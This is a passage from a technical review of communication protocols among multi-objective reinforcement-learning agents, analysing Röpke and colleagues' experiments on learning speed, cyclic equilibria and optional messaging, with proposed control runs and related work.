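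The follower's two steps, one before play and one after, are also almost identical. Both use the same π′ when the leader announces a policy, and the same column of the follower's table when the leader announces an action, because the leader has to play what it announced. Only one entry in the table changes between the steps, and only slightly, so the second step has nearly the same effect as doubling the follower's policy learning rate for that round.

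In the Game 3 example, player 2's step was 20 per cent larger when it knew the leader's policy than if it had assumed an even mixture. Taking the step twice roughly doubles the total movement. Even the 20 per cent overstates the message's effect, since an independent learner also comes to expect (3.7, 0.3) and (2.7, 1.3) after playing against the same policy for a while.

Game 3 is also a poor test for gains from coordination. L is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, and M is better for player 2 whatever player 1 does, so neither needs to know the other's plans to find the equilibrium. The additional steps explain a steeper learning curve in this game more easily than coordination does.

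The value table should slow the agents down at first, which complicates this account. Suppose each agent plays its two actions equally often, with a learning rate of 0.01. After 200 plays, an independent learner has updated each of its two estimates about 100 times, which moves them 63 per cent of the way to the true values. An agent with a joint-action table has updated each of its four entries only about 50 times, which moves them 39 per cent of the way. Since both utility functions are quadratic, the size of the policy steps is proportional to the square of these fractions, so the steps are 40 and 16 per cent of full size. Taking three steps instead of two makes up for only part of this difference.

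The joint-action table becomes an advantage later, because its entries do not go out of date. The agents should therefore learn slowly at first and then quickly, which fits the pattern Röpke and colleagues described in their workshop paper.

### The authors' reply on learning rates

Röpke and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They stress that independent learners would not get the same gain from a higher learning rate, because a higher rate can lead them to dominated equilibria more often. They describe this effect but don't report how often the learners reach those equilibria.

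The reply shows that a higher learning rate has a drawback, but it does not rule out the additional steps as the cause of the speed-up. Only Game 5 has a dominated equilibrium in single actions, so the comparison provides no evidence about Games 3 and 4. The additional steps also affect only the policy, increasing its updates by half. A fair comparison would raise the baseline's policy learning rate from 0.01 to 0.015 and keep its value learning rate unchanged.

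The earlier results even weaken the distinction. Röpke attributed the extra trials that ended at (R, R) at a learning rate of 0.05 to the follower's double update, and such trials would be expected if the second update acts like a higher learning rate. This side effect did not appear at 0.01, but raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.015 might not produce it in silent agents either.

### Runs that would separate the causes

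The closest thing to a control comes from earlier work on opponent modelling, in which agents estimate each other's policies without exchanging messages. Zhang and colleagues gave their agents a joint-action table, and each agent estimated the other's policy from that agent's last 100 actions. The agents then averaged the table over this estimate, much as they would over an announced policy, and took one policy step per round.

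In the earlier version of Game 5, when both agents modelled their opponents, the share of (L, L) rose from 26 to 56 per cent and that of (M, M) fell from 65 to 29 per cent. When only player 1 modelled its opponent, (L, L) reached 71 per cent. Agents can therefore reach very different outcomes without sending messages. But Zhang and colleagues also raised the modelling agents' learning rate for values from 0.05 to 1, so these agents learned the payoff for a pair of actions from a single play. The results do not separate the effect of the table and the opponent model from that of faster value learning, and they concern where the agents settled rather than how quickly.

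Announcing a policy avoids the error and delay of estimating it from observed actions. If the opponent mixes two actions evenly, a frequency from 100 plays is typically off by about five percentage points, and it lags behind when the opponent changes policy. Zhang and colleagues suspected that wrong or outdated estimates kept opponent modelling from helping in games without equilibria. Rădulescu and colleagues later got agents that did not communicate to settle on approximate equilibria in such games by combining opponent modelling with learning that anticipates the opponent's next update. Comparing announced policies with estimated ones would show how much the message itself helps.

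The following six runs would separate the main causes, if all used the same learning rates and starting values.

| Run | What the agent knows of the other's policy | Value table | Policy steps per agent in two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published baseline | Nothing | Own actions | 2 |
| Baseline with an additional step | Nothing | Own actions | 3 |
| Silent modelling | Estimate from observed actions | Joint actions | 2 |
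| Silent modelling with an additional step | Estimate from observed actions | Joint actions | 3 |
| Policy messages with one step per round | Announced policy | Joint actions | 2 |
| Published policy protocol | Announced policy | Joint actions | 3 |

Comparing the first two runs would measure the effect of the additional step alone. Comparing the first and third would show the combined benefit of the joint-action table and seeing other agents' actions. Comparing the third with the fifth, and the fourth with the sixth, would isolate the effect of the message. If silent modelling with an additional step learned as fast as the published protocol, the message would have contributed nothing to the speed.

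In the fifth run, the follower should drop its later update but keep the one before play, so that it can still respond to the message in time.

These runs also need a better measure of speed than an averaged utility curve. In Game 4, player 1 gets 17 at (L, L) and 13 at (M, M), so its average curve can rise more steeply because more trials end at (L, L). This could have affected the results for announced actions, which raised that share. It would be better to count the plays until the policies in each trial stay close to an equilibrium, and to report the counts separately for each equilibrium. The games are tiny and Röpke and colleagues have published their code, so the whole set would be easy to run.

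### Later work

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the policy communication experiment or a set of controls like the one above. The 2022 follow-up on commitment mentions that alternating commitment can lead to faster learning, but it relies on the original study for this and does not repeat the speed comparison with silent agents. Its experiments examine a hostile follower and an extended version of the protocol for self-interested agents.

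Röpke (2023) summarises the two cooperative protocols in *Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems* without adding new experimental runs. He emphasises their steadying effect, writing that they punish agents for straying too far from a suitable middle ground, and does not mention learning speed.

The extensions that Röpke and colleagues proposed in the original article, such as games with more actions and noisy payoffs, would also test policy messages better. Röpke suspected that the small number of actions in the benchmarks made the two cooperative protocols look more alike than they are. With more actions, one announcement would reveal a smaller part of the leader's policy, and the joint-action table would take longer to fill.

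## Separate policies for leading and following

In both cooperative protocols, an agent leads and follows with the same policy, which limits how far it can exploit the other's announcements. Röpke and colleagues drop this rule in a third protocol, self-interested action communication. Each agent learns one policy for leading and a separate response policy for every message it might receive, so it learns four policies in a game with three actions. The agent can then push for its favourite outcome when it leads and fully exploit the other agent's announcement when it follows.

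### One round of play

1. The leader draws an action from its leading policy and announces it.
2. The follower selects its response policy for that message and draws an action from it. Unlike a cooperative follower, it does not update its policy first.
3. Both agents play, and the leader must play what it announced.
4. Each agent observes its payoff list. The leader updates its estimate for the action it announced, and the follower updates its estimate for the action it gave in reply to that message.
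5. Each agent takes one step on the policy it has just used.

The agents then swap roles. The leader never learns which action the follower chose, because Röpke and colleagues assume that self-interested agents do not share this information. The leader estimates the value of an announcement as the average payoff that followed it, which reflects the follower's reply. It can therefore learn the advantage of announcing first, which a cooperative leader cannot. In Game 4, once player 2 has learned to answer L with L and M with M, player 1 learns that announcing L earns it 17 and announcing M earns it 13.

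The learning rates are 0.01 for leading and 0.05 for following. Röpke and colleagues chose a higher rate for followers because they must learn several responses in the time a leader learns one policy. In 5,000 plays of a three-action game, an agent leads 2,500 times and updates its leading policy each time. It also follows 2,500 times, but each response policy receives only about 833 updates if all messages are equally common. The higher following rate should also help the leader, because the follower's responses can stabilize before the leader settles on one message.

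### Equilibria that repeat in a cycle

An agent with separate policies may play differently from one round to the next even after it has stopped learning. Röpke and colleagues describe such behaviour with cyclic policies, which are sequences of ordinary policies that an agent plays in order and then repeats. They adapted the matching equilibrium concept from work by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman on games with changing states. Two cyclic policies form a cyclic Nash equilibrium if neither agent can gain by switching to another cyclic policy while the other agent keeps its own:

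uᵢ(E[pᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)]) ≥ uᵢ(E[pᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)]) for every alternative πᵢ′.

Here πᵢ is agent i's cyclic policy, π₋ᵢ is the other agent's, and E averages the payoff lists over the whole cycle.

A simple example is the earlier game, in which matching on A gives the agents rewards of (10, 2), matching on B gives (2, 10) and a mismatch gives nothing. Alternating between A and B together is worth 36 to each agent, compared with 20 for repeating either outcome forever. Suppose one agent deviates and matches the other with probability x in the A rounds and y in the B rounds. The average rewards are then (5x + y, x + 5y). Both are highest when x and y are 1, so deviating never benefits either agent.

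Game 4 takes a little more work. Alternating between (L, L) and (M, M) gives an average of (3.5, 1.5), which is worth 14.5 to player 1 and 5.25 to player 2. Suppose player 1 plays L with probability x when player 2 plays L, and with probability y when player 2 plays M. The average is then

(3 + x/2 − y, 1.5 − y/4).

Both numbers are highest at x = 1 and y = 0, which is what player 1 does in the cycle. If player 2 deviates in the same way, the average is

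(2 + 1.5x, 1.75 − x/4 − y/2).

Raising y only lowers the second number, so player 2 should keep y at 0. Player 2's utility then rises steadily with x, from 3.5 at x = 0 to 5.25 at x = 1. Neither player can gain by deviating, so the cycle is an equilibrium. It is also a compromise, since each player gets less than at its own preferred equilibrium but more than at the one the other player prefers.

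The article's definition averages over the whole cycle, whereas Röpke's thesis requires that neither agent could gain in any single phase judged by itself. The two definitions give different results for the thesis's version of Game 4, where the payoff at (L, M) is (1, 2). As in the earlier version of Game 5, (L, L) is not quite a Nash equilibrium, because player 2 gains slightly by trading some of the first objective for more of the second. In the cycle, however, the (M, M) rounds already supply enough of the second objective, so player 2 does best by always answering L with L. The cycle is therefore an equilibrium under the article's definition but not under the thesis's.

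### What the agents learned

In Games 4 and 5, the average utilities rise and fall as the agents change roles. Röpke and colleagues found that each leader announces the part of the equilibrium it prefers and the follower goes along with it. They believe this was the first time cyclic Nash equilibria had emerged in multi-objective normal-form games.

They report faster learning for both cooperative protocols but not for this one. This fits the suspicion that the extra learning steps, rather than the messages, produced much of the earlier speed-up, because a self-interested agent takes one policy step per round, just like an agent without messages. But it also has more policies to learn, which could have offset any speed-up from the messages.

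The thesis gives shares of late play for a version in which leaders and followers both used a learning rate of 0.05.

| Game and outcome | Without messages (per cent) | Separate policies (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Game 2, (L, R) or (R, L) | 99 | 60 |
| Game 2, (L, L) or (R, R) | 1 | 40 |
| Game 3, (L, M) | 84 | 88 |
| Game 4, (L, L) | 15 | 14 |
| Game 4, (M, M) | 82 | 83 |
| Game 5, (L, L) | 26 | 19 |
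| Game 5, (M, M) | 65 | 70 |
| Game 5, (R, R) | 4 | 7 |

In Game 4, agents in a cycling trial play (L, L) and (M, M) equally often. The overall share of (L, L) was 14 per cent, so at most about 28 trials in 100 were cycling, and these caused the swings in the average curves. Most of the others had settled at (M, M) for both roles.

In the later article, where the leader learned more slowly, the share of (L, L) in Game 4 rose above the level without messages but stayed well below half. Röpke and colleagues attribute the rise to the agents' freedom to play differently in each role. But the agents in the thesis had the same freedom and showed no rise, so the change in learning rates probably matters too. Once player 2 reliably answers M with M, player 1 gets more from announcing L only if player 2 answers it with L more than about 81 per cent of the time. A leader that learns as fast as its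 follower may stop announcing L before player 2 reaches that rate. M was also a worse answer to L under the later article's payoffs, which would help player 2 learn to answer L with L.

Game 3 has only one equilibrium, (L, M), but the utilities also oscillate there. In some trials, player 1 never learns that L is its best answer to M. Röpke and colleagues again suggest that lopsided payoffs are harder to learn, and the shape of player 1's utility function supports this. If player 1 answers M by playing L with probability p, its expected payoff is (2 + p, 2 − p), which has a utility of 8 + 2p². Even with accurate values, the slope with respect to the θ for L is 4p²(1 − p), which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 but only 0.036 when p is 0.1. A follower that drifts towards M early therefore gets only a very small gradient back towards L.

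In Game 5, the agents reached the dominated equilibrium, (R, R), more often. Röpke and colleagues suggest that this may be because each agent can now learn a different equilibrium for each role, which gives two chances instead of one that (R, R) will be among them. This would roughly double the number of trials in which (R, R) appears, but the agents would play it in only half the rounds of most of those trials. If the chance in each role were the same as before, the overall share of (R, R) would not change. The increase must therefore have another cause as well. One possible cause is that each policy learns from fewer plays, which leaves less time to explore. The followers' higher learning rate in the article could have the same effect.

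### Answering each message separately

The follower's objective can also lead to different choices than maximising SER would. A follower tries to maximise the utility of its average payoff for one message at a time, while SER depends on the average over all plays.

Suppose player 2 leads in Game 2 and announces L and R equally often. If it announces L, player 1 can copy it and get (4, 0), worth 16, or play R and get (2, 2), worth 8. If it announces R, copying gives (0, 4), worth 16, and playing L gives (2, 2). Player 1 therefore learns to copy in both of its response policies. Over many rounds, however, copying gives player 1 an average of (2, 2), worth only 8. If player 1 ignored the messages and always played L, it would average (3, 1), worth 10.

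Copying is in fact as bad for player 1 as any response rule can be. Let a be the probability that it answers L with L, and b the probability that it answers R with L. Its average payoff is (1 + a + b, 3 − a − b), which is worth

8 + 2(a + b − 1)².

Copying means a = 1 and b = 0, which makes the squared term zero. Always playing L makes both probabilities 1 and gives the highest possible value, 10.

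The leader does not have this problem, because its objective averages over all its announcements. When player 1 copies a single announcement, the result is (4, 0) or (0, 4), and both are worth 0 to player 2. But if player 2 makes the two announcements equally often, it averages (2, 2), which is worth 4 to it, the most it can get in this game.

This also explains the thesis results for Game 2. When player 1 leads, player 2 answers with the opposite action, which gives (L, R) or (R, L). When player 2 leads, player 1 copies it, which gives (L, L) or (R, R). Each pair of outcomes should then make up half of the plays, and Röpke measured 60 and 40 per cent. He and his colleagues attribute the variety to agents learning different policies in different trials, because a follower can exploit any announcement. If the agents optimise for each message separately, much the same mixture should result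 without that assumption.

If player 1 did optimise over all messages, it could not keep its utility of 10 for long, because once it always played L, player 2 would announce R more often and restore the balance. No pair of rules would be stable, because player 1 could always upset the balance and player 2 could always restore it. Game 2 has no Nash equilibrium for the same reason. Player 1 gets less utility by answering each message separately, but the game then has a stable outcome.

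Rădulescu and colleagues had found the same trade-off with signals from outside the game. In a correlated equilibrium, an outside source recommends an action to each player, and neither player gains by departing from its recommendation. The researchers recommended each of the four pairs of actions in Game 2 equally often. The agents kept following the recommendations when they judged each one separately. When they judged their average payoff over all recommendations, they gradually stopped, because player 1 gets 8 by obeying and 10 by always playing L.

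They consider the separate calculation appropriate when a signal stays the same for a long time, as when an electricity price holds for an hour while a household decides which appliances to run. In the communication protocol, a new message can arrive at every play, so the calculation over all messages is the appropriate one under SER.

The same mismatch affects the two roles, because an agent also optimises its leading and following rounds separately. Suppose player 1 always leads to (L, L) in Game 5, with payoffs of (4, 1). When player 2 leads, it prefers (M, M), which gives it a utility of 6, to (R, R), which gives it 4.5. Over the whole cycle, though, player 2 would do better with (R, R), even though that equilibrium on its own is worse for both players. Alternating (L, L) with (R, R) gives average payoffs of (2.75, 2), worth 5.5 to player 2, while alternating (L, L) with (M, M) gives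 (3.5, 1.5), worth 5.25. Choosing (R, R) instead of (M, M) would reduce player 1's utility over the cycle from 14.5 to about 11.6.

### Announcing a whole policy

A self-interested leader could avoid revealing its exact move by announcing its whole policy. This would also remove the follower's problem in Game 2, because one message would then cover many plays. If player 2 announced that it would play L and R equally often, player 1 would calculate that it could get 10 by always playing L, and would stop copying. Player 2 would then get 3 instead of 4, so the two players would disagree about which kind of message to use.

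The protocol cannot handle such messages, however, because it stores a separate response policy for every message. This works when there are two or three possible messages, but there are infinitely many policies, since the probability of L can be any number from 0 to 1. Even if probabilities are rounded to whole percentages, a three-action game has 5,151 policies. An agent follows only 2,500 times in a run, so it would never receive most of these messages.

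The follower instead needs a function that takes any policy as input and returns a response, so that what it learns from one message carries over to similar ones. In Game 2, the best responses are simple functions of the announced policy, but the agents have to learn them from payoffs. Player 1's best response also jumps from always playing R to always playing L when the announced policy crosses an even mixture, which is the policy player 2 would like to announce. Röpke and colleagues suggested using deep neural networks to learn the response function but left this to future work.

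### Followers that respond to any policy

The best results so far for self-interested followers come from *Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2022). Earlier methods usually retrained the follower after every change in the leader's policy. Gerstgrasser and Parkes train a single follower network in advance, against a different random leader policy in each episode. Besides its usual observations, the network receives a description of what the leader does in a fixed set of situations. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, these are the first move, the move after the follower cooperates and the move after the follower defects. Once the follower can respond well to any such description, Gerstgrasser and Parkes train the leader against it, updating the description at the start of every episode.

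They tested the method on 12 two-action games, each repeated for ten steps per episode, with single-number payoffs. In every game, it reached or came very close to the leader's best possible result after about 50,000 steps, including the follower's training. An earlier method that retrained the follower each time needed at least 500,000 steps, and in most of the harder games it was still far from the best result after two million. Another earlier method reached similar final results, but these were reported only after 1.28 billion steps and without learning curves, so it may have reached them much sooner.

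Gerstgrasser and Parkes also applied their method to a version of the video game Space Invaders in which one player can sell bullets to the other. The buyer earns ten times as much as the seller for each alien it shoots, so both can gain from trade. The leader, whether buyer or seller, learned to set a price that gave it most of the gain.

The questions also help the leader learn. Gerstgrasser and Parkes proved that two standard learning methods can fail to find the leader's best policy if the follower responds perfectly from the first step. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a leader may need to threaten to retaliate against defection. A follower that knows about the threat always cooperates, so the leader never has to carry it out and gets no useful feedback about it. When the leader has to answer a question about defection in every episode, its answer affects how the follower plays, and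 the leader can learn from the result.

A similar failure can occur in a game without states. In Garrido-Merchán's coin-toss example, the leader gets 3.5 by committing to an even mixture of A and B, but its payoff from A is one higher than from B whatever the follower chooses. A leader that learns only from the payoffs of its actions will keep shifting towards A, lose the follower's cooperation and end up with 2. To do better, it has to learn how its policy changes the follower's response.

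The method would need some changes to work with Röpke and colleagues' games. The leader's answers are actions, so if a leader plays L and R with equal probability, a single answer would reveal only one of them. The follower would need many answers, or the probabilities themselves, to learn the mix. The roles in these experiments are fixed, and nobody appears to have tested whether two agents that take turns leading would learn as quickly.

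### Policies written as programs

Sending the policy itself is harder when it is a large neural network. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that such a policy may have millions of parameters, and that a network that takes them all as input would have to be larger still. Two networks with very different parameters can also behave identically, for instance when they have the same internal units in a different order.

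One method represents each agent's policy as a short computer program. A language model reads one agent's program and writes a response for the other, then revises it using error reports and the results of test games. The agents take turns being updated this way. In three small coordination games, they quickly reached the best joint outcome, in one case after a single update. In a harder task, in which two agents had to collect food together on a grid, performance varied widely and fell in later steps. These results provide little evidence about self-interested agents, because the matrix games give both agents the same payoff, the food task always requires cooperation, and the method keeps whichever pair of programs has the highest total reward. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) also has a language model write a best response to opponents' source code, or to a summary of it when there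 are too many opponents.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) let language models submit programs that could read each other's code. The models produced cooperative, payoff-maximising and deceptive strategies. A program can base its action on what the other program would do, so a readable program can reward cooperation even in a game played only once.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) examines this kind of reciprocity in a two-player game. One player reads the other's complete strategy and decides whether to split a sum equally or keep it all, and then they swap roles. Glass wrote nine strategies in plain English and had a language model apply each of them to every other. A strategy that shares only with those that would share with it scored highest, and one that never shares scored lowest. With the payoffs Glass used, receiving one share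 made up for giving about five, so looking cooperative to others was an advantage.

The strategies did not learn, so the tournament provides no evidence about learning speed. But it does illustrate a limitation of Röpke and colleagues' self-interested agents. A follower in their protocol receives only the action the leader has announced for this round, and it chooses its reply without accounting for how the other agent will treat it when they swap roles.

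## Learning when to send a message

In the protocols so far, the leader must send a message every round. In another protocol, hierarchical communication, Röpke and colleagues let the leader stay silent, and each agent learns how often to send messages. They wanted to find out in which games agents benefit from messages.

### Two levels of learning

Each agent has a silent protocol, in which it acts as an independent learner, and one of the three communicating protocols: announced actions, announced policies, or separate policies for leading and following. It keeps a different set of estimates and policies for each protocol, so it can play quite differently in a silent round and in a round with a message.

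When an agent leads, it uses an upper policy to choose whether to send a message. The probability of sending one, s, starts at one half. If the leader chooses silence, it sends an empty message. Both agents then play the round by the protocol the leader chose.

After the round, each agent updates the lower protocol it has just used. It also updates its upper policy, which has a payoff estimate for each protocol, Q(send) and Q(silent), both starting at zero. The update works as it does for ordinary actions. With q again standing for the expected payoff list, the slope with respect to the θ for sending is

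s(1 − s) · ∇u(q) · (Q(send) − Q(silent)).

If the two protocols pay the same, the slope is zero and the sending rate stays where it is.

The follower also updates its upper policy, even though the leader made the choice. An agent's estimate for sending therefore combines rounds in which it sent a message with rounds in which it received one, so the agent cannot learn that only sending helps.

Röpke and colleagues set the learning rate to 0.01 for the upper policy and 0.05 for everything below it. The upper policy has to change slowly so that the agents try both protocols fairly, and the lower protocols have to learn quickly so that the agents compare them at their best. After fifty updates, an estimate has moved 92 per cent of the way to its true value at a rate of 0.05, but only 39 per cent at 0.01. When the researchers lowered the rate for the lower protocols, the sending rates varied more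 between runs, because the upper policy favoured whichever protocol happened to do better early on.

### Cooperative messages in games with several equilibria

In Games 4 and 5, agents with cooperative protocols send messages about half the time on average, but the rate varies widely between runs. In some runs, one agent always sends and the other never does, and the agents alternate between their preferred equilibria. When cooperative messages were compulsory, such cycles did not occur, because each agent had only one policy.

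A calculation for Game 4 shows what keeps the cycle going. Suppose the agents have settled at (L, L) in rounds with messages and at (M, M) in silent rounds. Sending is then worth (4, 1) and silence (3, 2). Substituting the average into the utility functions gives

13 + 2s + 2s² for player 1 and 6 − s − s² for player 2.

Player 1 always gains by sending more and player 2 by sending less, so player 1 ends up sending every time it leads and player 2 never sends. If the two protocols had settled the other way round, player 2 would send instead.

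The content of the messages matters little once this cycle has formed. The follower plays by the protocol the leader chose, so silence also signals which equilibrium to play. Two silent protocols with separate policies should be able to support the same cycle, and running them would show whether the messages contribute anything.

In other runs, both agents settle on one protocol. Röpke and colleagues explain that the agents find an equilibrium with one protocol before the other, so they use it more often and neglect the other. For example, suppose the agents have learned to play (M, M) under the silent protocol but still play at random after messages. Staying silent is then worth 13 to player 1 and 6 to player 2, while sending a message is worth only about 9.5 and 3.8. Both agents turn to silence, so they have few further chances to improve their play after messages.

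Chance can start this process even if the two protocols give the same rewards. Suppose both always give (2, 2), and in the first 100 rounds the leaders choose the first protocol 55 times and the second 45 times. The estimate for the first has then moved 42 per cent of the way from zero to its true value, and the estimate for the second 36 per cent, so the first looks better. The difference disappears with more plays, but by then the upper policy has shifted.

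### Optional and compulsory messages compared

In his thesis, Röpke found that cooperative action communication no longer sped up learning when agents could choose to stay silent. He attributes this to the larger number of options the agents have to learn.

The number of updates supports the same conclusion. If the agents use the communicating protocol only half the time, its policy gets three updates in four plays, compared with six if they always use it. The silent protocol's policy gets only two, while an independent learner gets four.

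The table uses the thesis's results to compare where the agents settled, measured as shares of late play. It includes the midpoint between the results for silent and compulsory communication as a simple prediction for agents that use each protocol half the time.

| Outcome and type of message | Silent (per cent) | Compulsory (per cent) | Midpoint (per cent) | Optional (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
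| Game 1, (L, R) or (R, L), separate policies | 77 | 47 | 62 | 63 |
| Game 2, (L, R) or (R, L), separate policies | 99 | 60 | 80 | 84 |
| Game 4, (L, L), announced actions | 15 | 36 | 26 | 26 |
| Game 4, (M, M), announced actions | 82 | 57 | 70 | 70 |
| Game 5, (R, R), announced actions | 4 | 11 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Game 5, (R, R), announced policies | 4 | 7 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Game 5, (R, R), separate policies | 4 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

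In Games 1, 2 and 4, the midpoint predicts the results well, including those of the self-interested agents, which returned to the compromise outcomes (L, R) and (R, L) once messages became optional. Röpke and colleagues conclude that optional messages help these agents coordinate more accurately, but the agents reach the compromise almost as often if they play half their rounds in silence and learn nothing new about coordination.

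In Game 5, by contrast, agents using any of the three types of message almost stopped playing (R, R), the equilibrium that is worse for both than (M, M). The upper policy probably explains this, because it lets agents abandon a protocol that has become stuck. They should stay at (R, R) only if both protocols get stuck there. If the protocols learn independently, the chance of this for announced actions is about 0.11 · 0.04, or roughly 0.4 per cent, which is close to the 0.5 per cent that Röpke measured. A second protocol thus slows the agents down but protects them from settling too early on a bad equilibrium, though two silent protocols might protect them just as well.

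### Self-interested agents without an equilibrium

When agents have separate policies for leading and following, player 1 gradually sends messages more often in Games 1 and 2, and player 2 less often. In longer runs, Röpke and colleagues found that the rates approached 80 per cent for player 1 and 20 per cent for player 2.

They think player 1 benefits early on because player 2 has not yet learned its best replies to player 1's messages. Player 2 already gets (2, 2), the best payoff it can hope for, when both agents are silent, so a message can only lower its payoff. Once the agents average (2, 2) under both protocols, the slopes are close to zero and the sending rates stop changing.

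The utility functions support this account. Suppose silence gives payoffs of (2, 2) and the estimated payoffs for sending are slightly unequal, at (2 + d, 2 − d). An agent that sends with probability s then expects a utility of 8 + 2s²d² if it is player 1 and 4 − s²d² if it is player 2. An imbalance in either direction therefore favours sending for player 1 and silence for player 2. The effect is weak, however. If d stayed at 0.2, player 1 would need roughly 3,000 plays to raise its probability of sending from 50 to 80 per cent, which fits the need for longer runs.

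The imbalance may also outlast the early mistakes. When player 2 announces an action, player 1 learns to copy it, so the payoffs jump between (4, 0) and (0, 4). At a learning rate of 0.01, these jumps keep the estimate for sending about 0.1 away from (2, 2) on average. The jumps become rarer as player 2 sends less often, which would slow the drift. The rates of 80 and 20 per cent could therefore still be drifting very slowly.

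### Why a rate of one half is weak evidence

In the cooperative experiments, agents in Games 1 and 2 also send messages about half the time, with much less variation between runs than in Games 4 and 5. Röpke's thesis took this as a sign that agents in games without an equilibrium prefer at least some communication, because it helps them find a compromise. The later article gives a simpler explanation. The agents learn the same behaviour with and without messages, so both protocols yield the same payoffs and the upper policy receives no signal to change.

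One half is also where the upper policy starts. An agent that is indifferent to messages stays near this rate, and so does an agent that values an even mixture, so the rate alone cannot distinguish them. Starting the upper policy at 10 or 90 per cent would help, because indifferent agents would stay near the new starting point while agents that valued an even mixture would return towards one half. Another test would subtract a small amount from both payoffs for each message, which would lead indifferent agents to gradually stop sending.

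In Games 4 and 5, an average of one half can mean that agents always send in half of the runs and never send in the rest, so we can infer little from it about any single agent.

A related problem occurs in research on agents that invent their own signals. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) studied small games in which both agents could send messages without penalty before acting. They found agents whose messages gave information about their next action but had no effect on the other agent or the outcome. In Röpke and colleagues' protocols, a message does affect the follower, because the rules make the follower respond to it. However, the sending rate doesn't show whether that response makes any agent better off.

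### Did communication emerge?

The thesis and the article draw different conclusions from similar results. In the thesis, Röpke writes that agents in games with equilibria appear indifferent to communication, because they can find the equilibria without it. He sees a benefit only in games without equilibria. The article concludes that communication emerges among both cooperative and self-interested agents, and that the learning rates and the game determine how much they use it.

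The thesis describes the games with equilibria better, although "indifferent" fits the average better than the individual runs. An agent that has settled on one protocol strongly prefers it by then, but which one depends largely on early luck. In games without equilibria, the article's own explanation for the cooperative agents is that both protocols yield the same reward, which is an argument against a benefit. The clearest sign of a preference is player 1's rise to 80 per cent in the self-interested case, but player 2 moves in the opposite direction.

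Röpke and colleagues reply that their algorithm does not always find the best cycle. They argue that with a better algorithm, at least one agent would favour explicit messages in games with several equilibria. In Game 4, that agent could be player 1, which does better by alternating between the equilibria than by always playing (M, M), but player 2 would do worse. The agents could also cycle without messages, based on whose turn it is to lead. The researchers also argue that messages may help more in larger games, where independent learning becomes slow, but they have not tested this with optional messages.

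### Messages between agents with conflicting interests

The article compares its result for self-interested agents with those in *Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021). Earlier machine-learning studies had failed to get competing agents to communicate using standard reinforcement learning. Noukhovitch and colleagues varied how much the interests of a sender and a receiver overlapped, and found that the agents communicated more when the overlap was greater. Agents that were only partly in competition could learn to communicate, provided both benefited.

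Game 2 does not meet that condition, because player 1 gains from any imbalance and player 2 loses. Player 1 can still send often because the leader alone chooses the protocol and the follower has to follow it. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' setting, a receiver that gains nothing from messages can learn to ignore them. Player 2 cannot ignore messages, so it does the only thing it can and sends fewer of its own.

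Messages can remain useful when agents' interests conflict, even if the agents never settle. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a learning adviser that knows a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message about it. The receiver knows the adviser's current policy and chooses the action that is best for itself. If the adviser wants a higher action than the receiver does, no policy is stable. In simulations, the adviser keeps exaggerating, the receiver keeps correcting for it, and the meaning of the messages keeps changing. The messages still remain highly informative, and both sides do better than in the best equilibrium of the ordinary game. These messages reveal a hidden fact and do not bind the sender, so the result does not carry over directly to announced actions.

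### Recent tests of optional messages

No test of optional communication from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured learning speed. The closest, *When to Communicate* (Kaman, 2026), compares agents that always send, never send or decide when to send. The agents have to find a stationary target on a grid, and each sees only the squares around it. With five agents on a small grid, IC3Net, which learns from rewards when to send, succeeded in 89 per cent of episodes, compared with 18 per cent for a system that always sends and none for silent agents. The gap does not measure the benefit of choosing when to send, because Kaman ran the always-sending and silent systems only once each, and the always-sending system, as Kaman describes it, differs from IC3Net in learning from a shared reward.

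Kaman's method replaces the learned choice with a fixed rule under which an agent sends only when its beliefs differ enough from the other agent's. Chance results early in training therefore cannot lock agents into never sending. On a larger grid with ten agents, the rule raised success from 31 to 42 per cent at the best threshold, but on the small grid it did slightly worse than the learned choice. On the larger grid, the sending rate varied less during training when agents learned when to send than under the fixed rule at any threshold tested, although Kaman argues that learning this from rewards makes the rate unstable. All the success rates come from the last 100 of 1,000 training periods, so they do not show which agents learned fastest.

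Whether messages are worth sending also depends on what agents can find out without them. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) compares several message channels to silence in tasks where the agents have different degrees of physical contact. When a rigid connection between the agents already gave them the information they needed, the success rate with every channel was within 0.001 of the rate without messages. Without that connection, learned messages raised the success rate by 0.74 from a baseline of 0.24. In games with equilibria, Röpke's agents resemble the connected agents, because they usually coordinate well enough by learning from their payoffs.

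*Early to Share, Late to Save* (2026) proposes, like Röpke and colleagues, that agents must become competent before optional messages can help them. Its experiments pair two agents that navigate through buildings, and messages from an agent that has not learned the task can mislead its partner. However, the evidence that messages help is thin. The better-informed agent reached its goal in 8.9 per cent of attempts with messages and 8.7 per cent without, while an agent working alone did so in 9.2 per cent.

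## Sharing intended actions and plans in larger cooperative tasks

In the five benchmark games, every play starts from the same position and the two players value the outcomes differently. When robots explore a building together, however, each action changes the situation in which they act next, and each robot sees only what is near it (partial observation). Researchers usually give such a team one shared reward, so no agent gains by exploiting another. An agent's announcement can still turn out to be wrong, because the agent may change its plan after hearing from its teammates.

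### When everyone revises at once

*Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two cars at a crossroads. Both announce "wait", so each then decides to move, expecting the other to give way, and they collide. The paper calls such a mismatch between the announced and the final action "message deceiving", although the deception is unintentional.

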